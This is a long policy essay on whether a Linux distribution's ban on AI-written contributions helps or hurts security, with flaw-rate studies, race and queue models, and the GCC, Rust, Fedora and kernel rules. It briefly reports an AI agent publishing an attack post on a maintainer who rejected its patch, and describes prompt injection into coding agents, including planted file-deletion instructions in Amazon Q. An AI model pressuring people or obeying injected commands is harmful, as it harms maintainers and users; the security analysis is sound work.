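AI code that developers have reviewed looks better. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code credited to an AI tool in its comments with code of similar size that people had written earlier in the same public project. A static analysis tool raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. In C, however, the AI code did worse on both measures. Developers had chosen to keep the AI code, often after editing it, and those who credit a tool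 in a comment may be more careful than those who don't.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. A search for risky patterns in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of people's, including requests that maintainers later rejected. Within 90 days, maintainers reversed 6.1% of merged changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from another agent, Devin. Reversal rates therefore differed more between these two agents than between either agent and people.

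Security repairs may be harder to get right. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that agents had proposed. Of these, 104 (15.4%) set off at least one new security alert, and maintainers still merged many of the flawed ones. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 302,579 commits, or recorded changes, that carried an AI tool's name. The commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Neither study had a human comparison, and people's repairs also go wrong, so these rates don't show that AI is worse. But review does let some flaws through, even though maintainers seem to be wary. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that maintainers merge agents' security-related requests less often than agents' other requests and take longer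 to review them.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had traced 78 CVEs to AI-written code. It attributes one, a weakness in the encryption library wolfSSL, to Devin. The monthly number rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. But five of the ten newest entries concerned a single program, the AI agent OpenClaw. Calculating a rate from these counts would require knowing how much code the tools wrote in total.

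AI-written code that developers have reviewed therefore isn't clearly more dangerous per line than code they write themselves. Code in C may be an exception, and none of these researchers looked specifically at distributions' packaging scripts or backports. People also make serious mistakes, such as Debian's OpenSSL flaw.

### The same flaw rate, but more code

A distribution could still end up with more flaws if AI lets contributors write more code and reviewers have no more time to read it. Pogorelec reports that OX Security, a company that sells security tools, analyzed more than 300 repositories and found AI code no worse per line, but considered its volume a problem. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests changed a median of 495 lines, compared with 52 for people's. About 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained a risky pattern, twice the human rate, although the difference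 per line was negligible.

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 lines a month with one flaw in every 1,000 lines, and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws. Four flaws a month then get through. If the amount of code doubles and the flaw rate stays the same, the reviewers have half as much time for each line. If they then catch only 30% of the flaws, 14 a month get through.

| Situation | Flaws submitted | Flaws reviewers catch | Flaws that get through |
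|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20,000 lines, same review time | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 20,000 lines with half as many flaws per line | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 20,000 lines, plus a model that catches 70% of what people miss | 20 | 6, then about 10 more | About 4 |

The number of flaws that get through review rises from four to 14, although the code is no worse. Without more review, AI-written code would need about 71% fewer flaws per line than human code to bring the number back to four.

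The 70% in the last row comes from Sun and colleagues, who asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Evidently they could have avoided many of these mistakes, but they caught them only when asked to review the code. A model might do worse on flaws that people miss, which may be harder to spot, and someone would have to deal with its false alarms. Using a different model as the reviewer could help. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote a working, secure solution to 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best model alone.

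Reviewers can also keep to their usual pace. If Debian's security team gives every line the same attention as before, the extra code causes delays instead of new flaws. The amount of security work depends mainly on how many flaws people find. For example, Andreas Metzler's backport for Exim would have been about as long if a model had written it. The volume argument is stronger for new packages and native programs, where a contributor with a coding agent can choose to produce much more than before.

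### A trusted name as a security control

Maintainers can judge a contribution partly by who made it, and reviewers tend to look less closely at work from someone with a good record. Provenance therefore matters for security as well as copyright, although an attacker can also build up a good record.

Someone using the name Jia Tan did this with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux distributions. Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021 and then did useful work. In 2022, other accounts that probably belonged to the same operation complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and pressed him to share control. Collin, an unpaid volunteer who had mentioned problems with his mental health, gradually did so. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. One of them, in February 2024, contained a backdoor that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on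 a machine through its OpenSSH server.

Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive that distributions download, but not in the public repository where people normally look at changes. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but Debian and some other distributions had added a patch that caused it to load the compression library. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Debian system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the backdoor and made it public on 29 March 2024. By then it was in Debian's testing and unstable versions, but not in the stable release.

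### Would a ban stop someone who lies?

AI probably makes parts of such an operation easier. Jia Tan needed more than two years of competent patches and patient emails, and apparently several supporting identities. A model can produce much of this and give each identity its own style. One attacker would still have to wait years, but could build up dozens of identities at the same time.

Agents can also pressure maintainers. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a patch from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him.

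A ban on AI-written contributions would hardly hinder someone like Jia Tan, who was already lying about bigger things and could also lie about using AI. Projects have no dependable way to tell from the code that such a person used it. Liu and colleagues could study only commits that named an AI tool, and they warn that AI use may leave no reliable trace. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports that a major obstacle to automatic detection is the lack of code that people have labelled as AI-written. Geiger's ban would also have exempted XZ Utils because it is an upstream project.

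A ban could help a little in other ways. It might reduce the number of plausible patches from strangers, which would give maintainers more time to get to know the people who still send them. And if maintainers caught a contributor secretly using AI, they would learn that this person was willing to deceive them.

Identity checks work against dishonest contributors whether or not they use AI. Before giving someone the right to upload packages, Debian requires existing developers to vouch for that person's cryptographic key, usually after meeting them in person. This makes it much harder to invent a dozen developers in Debian than in an upstream project that knows its contributors only by email.

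Checking what a contributor delivers helps too. Anyone who had compared the XZ release archive with the repository could have seen the extra script. But release archives routinely contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so one more didn't look suspicious.

### Risks from the tools themselves

Honest contributors can also do harm by sending secrets to the company that runs a model. In spring 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Samsung then banned such tools on its devices and internal networks. At Debian, the secret might be an embargoed flaw or a developer's package-signing key. Debian's adopted text covers this risk, but Geiger's ban did not. People who use a hosted model also have to protect their credentials for it, and Pogorelec reports that leaks of credentials for AI services rose 81% in a year.

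Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for people to install a malicious package. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested this with "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept suggesting to Python programmers. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in about three months. Official Debian packages must build without network access from software already in Debian, so an invented dependency would make the build fail. This gives Debian's packages some protection, but it doesn't protect a contributor who installs the invented package on their own computer.

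Coding agents add another danger because they may act on what they read. A model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a file as text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a source file or bug report, and an agent that can run programs may carry them out with the contributor's permissions. In July 2025 someone slipped into the public repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the instructions in an update but said a formatting error had kept them from running.

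A misled agent on a Debian developer's machine might reach the signing key. Developers can reduce the danger by running agents in an isolated environment with no keys and little network access. A ban on AI-written code wouldn't require this isolation. Gard Spreemann's option allowed agents to search packages for flaws, and an agent searching a hostile package can be misled just as easily as one writing a patch for it.

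## How much security would a ban cost?

Nobody has measured how much security a distribution gains or loses by restricting AI, but a simple calculation can still show where the loss would be large and where it would hardly matter. The rates, delays and workloads in it are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Measured numbers are given with their sources.

### Who finds the flaw first?

Three groups could find a given undiscovered flaw. Outsiders, such as upstream developers and security companies, find it at a yearly rate *e*, which also covers contributors to the distribution who search by hand. Contributors who search with AI find it at a rate *p*, and attackers at a rate *a*. A rate of 0.1 means that a group working alone would take ten years on average to find the flaw.

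If the groups search independently and their rates stay constant, the chance that the flaw is still unknown after *t* years is exp(−(*a* + *e* + *p*)*t*). Multiplying this by *a* and adding it up over all future times gives the chance that attackers find it first, *a*/(*a* + *e* + *p*). *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a race between one defender and one attacker.

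A ban on searching with AI sets *p* to zero. Few bans clearly go that far, so this is the harshest reading of them.

For a popular upstream program, let *e* be 0.9, *p* 0.1 and *a* 0.25. Attackers find a vulnerability first 20% of the time without a ban and about 22% with one. The distribution's own searches add little because so many other people are looking.

For native code that few outsiders examine, let *e* be 0.1, *p* 0.4 and *a* 0.1. The attackers' chance rises from about 17% to 50%, because the ban removes the people who did most of the searching.

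The chance that attackers find the flaw first approaches that 50% slowly, because without the AI users, outsiders and attackers together need five years on average to find it. Within the first year, attackers come first in 7.5% of cases without the ban and 9.1% with it. Over five years, roughly the support period of Debian 13, the figures are 16% and 32%. A project that tried such a ban for a year and then dropped it would lose little in this respect.

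Attackers may also change their behaviour. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attackers who see how well a system is defended before deciding how hard to search. Their paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the race is the same. In their equations, searching stops being worthwhile once the defenders' discovery rate multiplied by their repair rate reaches a threshold. If a defender exactly at that threshold halves the discovery rate, attackers start searching and win 29% of the races. The threshold rises when searching takes fewer resources, so better AI models could draw attackers to native code they used to ignore.

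### What does a slower repair add?

Even when a defender finds a flaw before attackers do, users remain at risk until the repair reaches them. If *h* is the daily chance that attackers start using a flaw once the upstream repair is public, the chance that they do so within *T* days is 1 − exp(−*hT*). At an *h* of 0.02, that chance is about 13% for a seven-day wait and 24% for a fourteen-day wait.

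Few flaws are that dangerous. The security blogger avleonov counted 1,638 Linux vulnerabilities in a roundup for May 2026. Seven showed signs of exploitation, and another 264 had public exploits. If ten flaws in a thousand had an *h* of 0.02 and attackers ignored the rest, delaying all thousand repairs by a week would let attackers use about one more flaw before its repair arrived. A team that recognised the ten and repaired them promptly would avoid most of the harm, so good triage can matter more than overall speed.

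The danger also changes from day to day. Copy Fail became public with a working exploit on 29 April, and by 3 May Debian, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had patched it, as Nestor (2026) reported in *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others*. Suppose *h* was 0.001 during the four weeks between the upstream repair and disclosure, and 0.2 afterwards. The risk is then 3% over those four weeks and 55% over the next four days. A distribution that finished patching five days sooner would have avoided nearly all of that risk.

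A ban might add less than a week to a repair. Andreas Metzler needed about 21 hours for the Exim backport, so no tool could have saved Debian a week there. Longer delays usually happen because nobody has started on the repair.

### When reports arrive faster than people can handle them

Cosandal and colleagues describe a queue in which reports arrive at random and a team works through them in order. If γ reports arrive each week and the team can handle μ, a report takes 1/(μ − γ) weeks on average from arrival to completion. A team that can handle ten reports a week and receives eight therefore needs 3.5 days on average. If a ban reduces its capacity to nine, the average doubles to seven days, and if the ban reduces it to eight, the team never catches up.

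If twelve reports arrive each week and the team still handles ten, the backlog grows by two a week. After a year it contains 104 reports, and a new one waits more than ten weeks. If AI tools raised the team's capacity by a quarter, the backlog would stop growing and the average wait would settle at two weeks.

Reports to the Linux kernel's security team have increased much more steeply. Willy Tarreau, whom Willison quotes, wrote that the team's list used to get two or three reports a week and by early 2026 was getting five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. A modest gain from faster drafting could not have been enough to handle that many more reports.

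Refusing AI-written reports would also shorten the queue. If the team turned away a third of its twelve weekly reports, the average would fall back to 3.5 days. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo developer, defended such rules on the oss-security list in July. He argued that projects that refuse LLM reports presumably consider most of them slop, and that sorting them burns out the people who would otherwise fix ordinary bugs. This is a good reason to refuse the reports if most are worthless, but refusing reports of real flaws leaves those flaws in the software.

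Many projects in GNOME, a desktop environment that many distributions ship, ban AI-generated text in bug reports, except for translations into English. In *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (Catanzaro, 2026), the person who tracked GNOME's security reports wrote that he had reviewed well over 100 probable AI reports in four weeks. He found that quality still varied but most were now quite good. He expected a ban to keep out the better reports, because experienced reporters would respect it and careless ones would keep submitting.

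In July, Catanzaro announced in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (GNOME, 2026) that he would stop forwarding security reports to the trackers of projects with such bans. He would tell the maintainers that a report existed, but if it was confidential, they could not open it in the tracker where it was filed. A ban on AI-written reports can therefore reduce *e* as well as *p*. In the example of the popular program, halving *e* and setting *p* to zero raises the attackers' chance from 20% to 36%, an increase of 16 percentage points, compared with two from banning AI searches alone.

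Catanzaro also wrote that he was getting tired of the job. He planned to stop tracking new reports on 1 November, and in July he had no successor. Schwartz's concern about burnout therefore applies to people who accept AI reports too.

### When would a ban come out ahead?

A ban might also keep flaws out of the code. Suppose the code contains *N* flaws without AI-written contributions and a fraction *x* more with them. Attackers then win the race for *N*(1 + *x*) × *a*/(*a* + *e* + *p*) flaws without a ban and *N* × *a*/(*a* + *e*) with one. The ban lowers the number they win if *x* is greater than *p*/(*a* + *e*).

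The table shows this calculation for the two examples and then adds the repair delay, assuming that a ban lengthens the delay from seven days to fourteen and that *h* is 0.02. It also assumes that an attack before the repair exists is no worse than one afterwards.

| Illustrative result | Popular upstream program | Little-examined native code |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find the flaw first, AI allowed | 20% | 17% |
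| Attackers find the flaw first, AI searches banned | 22% | 50% |
| Attackers find it first or attack during the delay, AI allowed | 30% | 28% |
| Attackers find it first or attack during the delay, AI banned | 41% | 62% |
| Extra flaws needed for the ban to come out ahead, ignoring delay | 9% | 200% |
| Extra flaws needed, including delay | 34% | 126% |

Under the ban, most of the security loss in the popular program comes from slower repairs, while in native code most of it comes from flaws that defenders don't find in time.

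A distribution's ban keeps out only the flaws that its own contributors would add, so the 9% is harder to exceed than it looks. If upstream developers write a popular program with AI, the distribution ships their mistakes despite the ban. For such programs, a ban on AI searches does little to help or harm security.

A ban could either improve or reduce the security of native code. In the earlier example of AI doubling the amount of code, the number of flaws that get past review rises from four a month to 14, an increase of 250%. If that rate continued until the total number of flaws had also grown by 250%, the ban would improve security overall, even in native code.

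AI review could reverse that result. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on changes known to have introduced vulnerabilities. The four best each found about three in four, and three of them together found about nine in ten. At that rate, only one or two of the 14 flaws would get through, fewer than the four that did without AI. But agents may do worse on flaws that human reviewers have already missed. All eight agents also missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than if their mistakes were independent.

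The case for a ban is strongest where contributors use AI to write much more native code and nobody uses it to review that code.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The calculation treats the searches as independent, but people who use similar models find similar flaws. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs found by AI agents with bugs found by people. In the median type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the human findings. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine Luna runs had found, and a 5% chance of finding one that all nine had missed.

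A distribution that replaces AI searches with the same amount of human searching may therefore find different flaws from those attackers' models find. This matters less for popular programs, because outsiders who use the same models will probably report the flaws. In native code, attackers may be the only outsiders running those models. If shared models raise *a* from 0.1 to 0.4 there, attackers find a flaw first 44% of the time without a ban and 80% with one.

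In *HoF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna made four passes over the code and found 65 of 95 flaws that AI had discovered earlier. A single pass found on average only 68% of what the same model found in four, so a second searcher using the same model can still find flaws that the first one missed.

Better models for both attackers and defenders can still shift the balance between them. Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which each attacker who uses a flaw attracts others. At first, attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before defenders repair it. If AI doubles the attackers' rates and the defenders' discovery and repair rates, the average becomes infinite. The number of attackers then grows faster than defenders discover flaws, so a few flaws that stay hidden for a long time dominate the average. In practice, attackers' interest doesn't grow without limit, as this result requires,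 but it remains plausible that faster repairs achieve little if discovery falls behind.

A project misses fewer flaws if people ignore its ban than if they obey it. If half of the AI searching in native code continues in secret, attackers find a flaw first 25% of the time, compared with 17% without a ban and 50% if everyone obeys. But the ban then keeps out less AI-written code. If Catanzaro is right about who obeys such rules, the project loses its careful AI users and keeps the careless ones.

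People may also leave under either policy, as Hertzog expected. In the queue with eight reports a week, losing one person in ten doubles the average delay. If allowing AI drove that person away, the other nine would need to do about 11% more work to make up for it. AI might let them do that, but nobody has counted how many people would leave under each policy.

### Do distributions with bans repair flaws more slowly?

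The nearest thing to a real comparison involves a kernel flaw called Fragnesia, and it shows no sign that a ban weakens security. The flaw lets an ordinary user take control of a machine and became public on 13 May 2026, according to Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*. Gentoo had banned AI contributions two years earlier, on 14 April 2024, as lyallp and Chiitoo (2024) noted on its forum. Yet Gentoo's *Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, and Fragnesia kernel vulnerabilities* (2026) announced on 19 May 2026 that the distribution's supported kernels had contained fixes "from day one", while the upstream releases were still vulnerable.

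An undated table in University of Tartu HPC's *Fragnesia Mitigation (CVE-2026-46300)* lists Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE as vulnerable and AlmaLinux as testing a patched kernel. Debian had no AI ban at the time. Debian's *CVE-2026-46300* page links two security advisories to the flaw. The first is number 6295, which came 30 advisories after the Exim advisory of 12 May. At the rate Debian issued advisories that summer, its users probably waited between a few days and three weeks for a fix.

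Gentoo's speed shows that a distribution with a ban can ship fixes quickly, but not that the ban made no difference. Gentoo follows new kernels closely and packages fixes before upstream releases them. It could also use the kernel developers' patches, whether or not those developers had used AI tools.

The age of a distribution's kernel can matter more than its AI policy. When Copy Fail became public, Sam James of Gentoo pointed out that upstream had fixed it in 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 but not in any kernel series before 6.18. Debian 13 uses 6.12, so its developers had more work to do than those of a distribution with a newer kernel.

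Counting only the days until a distribution repaired Fragnesia would also miss the effects of previous repairs. In a message that Jan Schaumann quoted, Hyunwoo Kim explained that the repair for an earlier flaw, Dirty Frag, had accidentally made Fragnesia possible on 5 May. A distribution that was slow to ship that repair would have avoided Fragnesia while still being exposed to Dirty Frag.

Distributions also differ in what they promise to maintain. Messmer (2026) writes in *comparing distribution security coverage* that Fedora supports each release for little more than a year, so most of its programs still get fixes from upstream. Red Hat supports its releases for longer but limits itself to the packages its staff can handle. Messmer criticises Debian for keeping programs after upstream support ends without telling users which ones will get security patches.

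These differences existed long before AI bans. LWN's *Another look at response times* compared how long Debian, Fedora, Gentoo, Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu took to fix the same flaws in 2005. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024) found similar delays at Arch and Fedora, but substantially different ones at Debian, Ubuntu, Amazon and several others.

Even within Debian, the time taken to fix a vulnerability varies widely. *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024) examined 23,290 fixes in five Debian releases. Debian had made 27.3% of them before the CVE was published, and the others took 147 days on average. The average was 65 days for one release and 213 for another, and Debian had no AI ban during either. Many of the slow fixes were probably for minor flaws that Debian had chosen to leave for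 later.

Comparing Gentoo before and after its April 2024 ban wouldn't show how the ban affected security either. Models found few serious flaws when the ban began, and everyone started receiving large numbers of good reports in 2026. If Gentoo's repairs have slowed since then, the increase in reports could be the reason, rather than the ban.

### A study that could answer the question

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI bans change repair times, but the material for one exists. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) collected 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects on GitHub, and tracked changes to 92 policy files. About 15% of the policies forbid AI-written code. Projects adopted their rules at different times, so researchers could compare the change in repair times at projects that had just introduced a ban with the change at similar projects that had not.

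Researchers could follow the same CVE through each distribution, from when the upstream fix is published to when the distribution releases the patched package. *Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (2023) examines how distributions such as Debian and Fedora handle vulnerabilities. VulnPatch's *Time-to-Fix Benchmarks* describes a service that tracks Debian, Fedora, Arch, Alpine and NixOS, but researchers would have to add Gentoo.

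Researchers comparing how quickly distributions repair flaws should include only flaws that each distribution's version contains, and compare packages of similar age and severity. They should keep flaws that were never repaired in the data, because otherwise a distribution that fixes the easy ones and abandons the rest will look fast. They should also count repairs that needed a second repair, as Dirty Frag's did. But only about a dozen operating systems ban AI-written code, so such a study could detect only a large effect.

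An experiment inside Debian would be more convincing, and is possible now that its developers are allowed to use AI. Willing maintainers could draft a random half of their backports with a model and write the rest by hand. They would record the hours spent, the days until release and any mistakes users later found. This would measure the tool's effect, but not whether people would obey a ban or leave because of it.

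Searching for flaws needs a separate trial. Volunteers could have a model examine a random half of Debian's native packages and repair the flaws it finds. The number found would give an estimate of *p*, and outsiders' reports about the other half over the next two years would give one of *e*. The attackers' rate would be harder to estimate, because attackers don't report what they find.

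## Can a rule protect provenance and still allow defensive use?

In native code, a ban on AI reduces security mainly by preventing AI searches for vulnerabilities. The copyright risk comes from submitted AI-written code, so a project can try to restrict that code and still allow the searches. The developers of the GCC compilers and the Rust programming language have written rules of this kind. Fedora instead accepts AI-written code if contributors disclose it, as the Linux kernel did until recently.

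### Letting a model analyse but not write

Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines legally significant contributions that "include LLM-generated content or are derived from LLM-generated content". A contribution becomes legally significant at around 15 lines, according to It's FOSS, and smaller changes by the same person can add up to that. The policy doesn't cover using a model for research, debugging, finding and reporting bugs, or help with patch review, as long as the output stays out of the contribution. Maintainers may also accept short AI-written changes that are clearly marked, and AI-written test cases of any length.

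The exception for test cases is useful for security. A model that finds a flaw usually produces an input that triggers it, and the project can keep that input as a test so the flaw doesn't come back. If a legal problem turned up later, the developers could delete the test without changing the compiler.

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers Rust's main code repository, says in summary that people may use LLMs to answer questions, analyse material, and check or review work, but "not to create". Anyone who uses a model to find a bug must verify the bug personally and disclose the model's role. Contributors write their own reports but may quote the model if they mark the quotations.

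Rust accepts some AI-written code as an experiment. A reviewer must agree in advance to look at it, the tests must cover every unusual case the author or reviewer can think of, and the change must be very unlikely to damage soundness, Rust's guarantee that ordinary code can't corrupt memory. If more than half of the changes merged in six weeks are AI-written, the project stops merging AI-written changes for at least ten days, including security fixes.

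Both policies become harder to apply when a model's report already contains a fix, which is common. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* even requires an AI assistant that finds a bug to write and test a fix, because the developers believe that it can do so in all but a few cases and does better while the details are still in its context. Someone who ran such a tool on GCC would see a fix that they might not be allowed to submit.

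| What the contributor does with the model's repair | GCC | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a two-line length check unchanged | Maintainers may accept it if marked | Allowed with disclosure if there is practically no other way to write it |
| Submits forty lines unchanged | Declined | Only under the experiment's conditions |
| Edits the forty lines and submits them | Declined | Only under the experiment's conditions |
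| Reads them, then writes a new repair from scratch | Unclear | Allowed |
| Submits only the model's test | Maintainers may accept it | Only under the experiment's conditions, unless trivial |

Either policy can allow very small repairs. But a person who submits eight two-line repairs from a model would exceed GCC's limit of around 15 lines, so somebody has to track each contributor's total. The Exim patch file had 161 lines, including headers and unchanged context, and a maintainer would have had to work out how many counted toward the limit.

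The word "derived" is ambiguous when a person rewrites a model's longer repair. A strict GCC maintainer could say that the new version derives from the model's, while a lenient one could say that the contributor used the model only for analysis. Rust expressly allows people to learn from a model's solutions and then write their own, but holds that "no amount of editing" turns AI-written text into human-written text. Rust's rule is clearer, although nobody can observe whether the contributor was looking at the model's answer while writing.

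Rust's rule also has a different purpose. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, gives three reasons for it, none of which concerns copyright. Polished code no longer shows that its author put in effort or understood it, easy code generation worsens the shortage of reviewers, and people waste reviewers' time by pasting the reviewers' questions into a model and pasting back the answers. Rust had 1,281 open change requests when Nelson wrote. Under the policy, reviewers have to review AI-written code only if they volunteer, and they may close requests that break the rules. A distribution worried about ownership would gain less from copying Rust's policy than from copying GCC's.

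The Rust policy holds AI-assisted work to a higher standard, and one critic in the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* objected that it creates a "presumption of inferiority." The higher standard seems reasonable for code whose errors can corrupt memory, because tests often miss such errors.

Allowing only analysis still takes up reviewers' time. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, reports that Sashiko, the kernel's review bot, finds real bugs but on difficult code also reports bugs based on invented details of how a processor works. The kernel developer Marc Zyngier finds these reports especially annoying because they are close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to disprove them. Tabba thinks such a report is worse than a missed bug. Rust limits this work by letting authors ignore a bot's comments until a human reviewer endorses them. The kernel developers run several leading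 models on each patch to filter out invented findings, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

### Asking people to disclose

Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) allows AI-assisted contributions, but contributors must disclose the use of AI when they take a significant part of the work from a tool "without changes". They should disclose other uses where that might be useful, but needn't disclose grammar and spelling corrections. A contributor who renames a few variables could argue that the obligation no longer applies. Rust's rule on editing prevents this argument. Fedora's reviewers may use AI for suggestions but can't leave the judgement of a contribution to it.

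The Linux kernel developers tried a permanent label for AI-assisted contributions. At their 2025 summit, Sasha Levin promised to write down a shared position but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rules, released with Linux 7.0, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model. *[PATCH] docs* proposed adding a warning to the patch submission guide that leaving the line out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

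In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reduced the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", since model names gave companies free advertising and were of little use to maintainers. Some developers wanted to abolish the label. Greg Kroah-Hartman, in an exchange quoted by Lorenzo Stoakes, wanted people to follow the rule instead, because he could see from the label that someone was using an LLM. David Hildenbrand found it of little help, since he couldn't tell whether the author of an unlabelled patch had used a model, or how the author of a labelled one had used it. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the uses, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

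By October, Kroah-Hartman supported Levin's proposal to remove the label, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart still thought clear expectations about AI use were needed, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds rejected any rule against using particular tools. The developers had not merged the change by mid-October, but the rules on the Linux kernel's documentation site no longer mention the label.

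Few people used the label at first. LWN's April statistics, which dr.molodetz.nl reproduces, show it on 31 commits in Linux 7.0 and on 105 of more than 12,000 waiting for a later release. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits had it by the seventh test version of Linux 7.3. Kernel developers believed real AI use was much higher. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Both AI use and honesty about it may have changed between April and October, so the rise doesn't measure either.

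A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a commit was made without AI. If AI helped with 20% of those commits, it was involved in about one in nine of the unlabelled ones, and if it helped with 40%, one in three. Reviewers can't reliably detect AI use from the code either. The Rust project tells contributors not to "play detective", because style is not evidence and people writing in a second language are among those most likely to be falsely accused.

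Rust's developers know that they can't enforce every part of their policy. They want to remove plausible deniability, so that a contributor has to choose between following the rule and knowingly breaking it. That gives moderators a simple reason to act when a lie is discovered. The policy probably has more influence on regular contributors, who have a reputation to protect, than on strangers, as curl's experience with its reporting form suggests.

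Disclosing AI use can help reviewers without doing much for provenance. One kernel maintainer wrote that he used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, so he needed it only when the patch arrived. The kernel developers therefore agreed to move it from the permanent commit record to the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). If a court later ruled against AI-written code, someone would have to search old mailing-list messages and match them to commits to find that code.

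LPAR objects that this will make the kernel's GPL licence unenforceable in the United States, because copyright owners there must identify the AI-generated parts of a work when they claim protection. That overstates the risk, since human-written parts keep their protection and much of the kernel is older than these models. But good records would make it easier to prove which parts are human-written. A distribution that wants disclosure for legal reasons should keep it in the commit or the package's changelog, where the contributor only has to add one line.

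### Keeping embargoed flaws on local machines

Contributors can keep an embargoed flaw from AI companies by running an open-weight model themselves. The main requirement is enough memory for the model's parameters. In a common compressed format that uses four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A model with 700 billion takes up 350 gigabytes, which requires a server with several expensive processors. Both need additional memory for the code they process, and compression makes a model somewhat less accurate.

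Speed is less of a problem because embargoes on the distros list last about a week, so a model that needs all night to draft a backport can still help. But a weaker model will make more mistakes, which reviewers have to catch. If only half of its drafts are right, using one for the three-hour backport in the earlier example saves time on average only when checking it takes less than an hour and a half.

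Nobody has published a comparison of local and hosted models on embargoed repairs. Willy Tarreau's experiment on his own computer shows that a local model can find a real kernel bug, but not how many others it would miss. Backporting is probably a safer use of a local model than judging an unfamiliar flaw, because the upstream patch already shows what has to change. The team could also have a stronger hosted model check the backport once the flaw is public.

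Debian could buy a server for its security team so that volunteers needn't buy their own hardware. The adopted text restricts "third-party AI services", which would not include Debian's own server, though Bécue's wording, "cloud-based AI", might have included it. A shared server would give its administrators access to embargoed reports, so the team would have to limit who runs it and how long it keeps logs. Even a local agent can leak a secret by searching the web for the faulty function's name, unless the team cuts off its network access.

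Local models protect confidentiality but leave the provenance problem where it was.

### Exceptions, opt-outs and rewritten repairs

A project with a ban could let its security team accept AI-written repairs in an emergency, much as NetBSD's leaders can approve AI-written code. Urgency doesn't change who owns the code, so the project would take a legal risk it otherwise refuses. It could mark the repair and have a person replace it later, but the replacement would need its own review and another update for users, and a busy team may never write it.

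Rust's experiment does the opposite, keeping AI-written code out of the most sensitive parts of the compiler. The policy lets project members make exceptions but strongly discourages them. Rust is trying to prevent new flaws, while a security exception is meant for fixing known ones. A security exception makes most sense when attackers are already using a flaw and no human can finish a repair soon. For ordinary short repairs, GCC's size limit achieves much the same without giving one team special powers.

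Hertzog wanted an opt-out for maintainers and teams. People who might otherwise leave Debian could then keep LLMs out of the "small corner" they look after, which could preserve expertise that no model replaces. But contributors would have to look up the rule for each package, and in a native program such as dpkg, a maintainer's refusal has the same effect as a project-wide ban.

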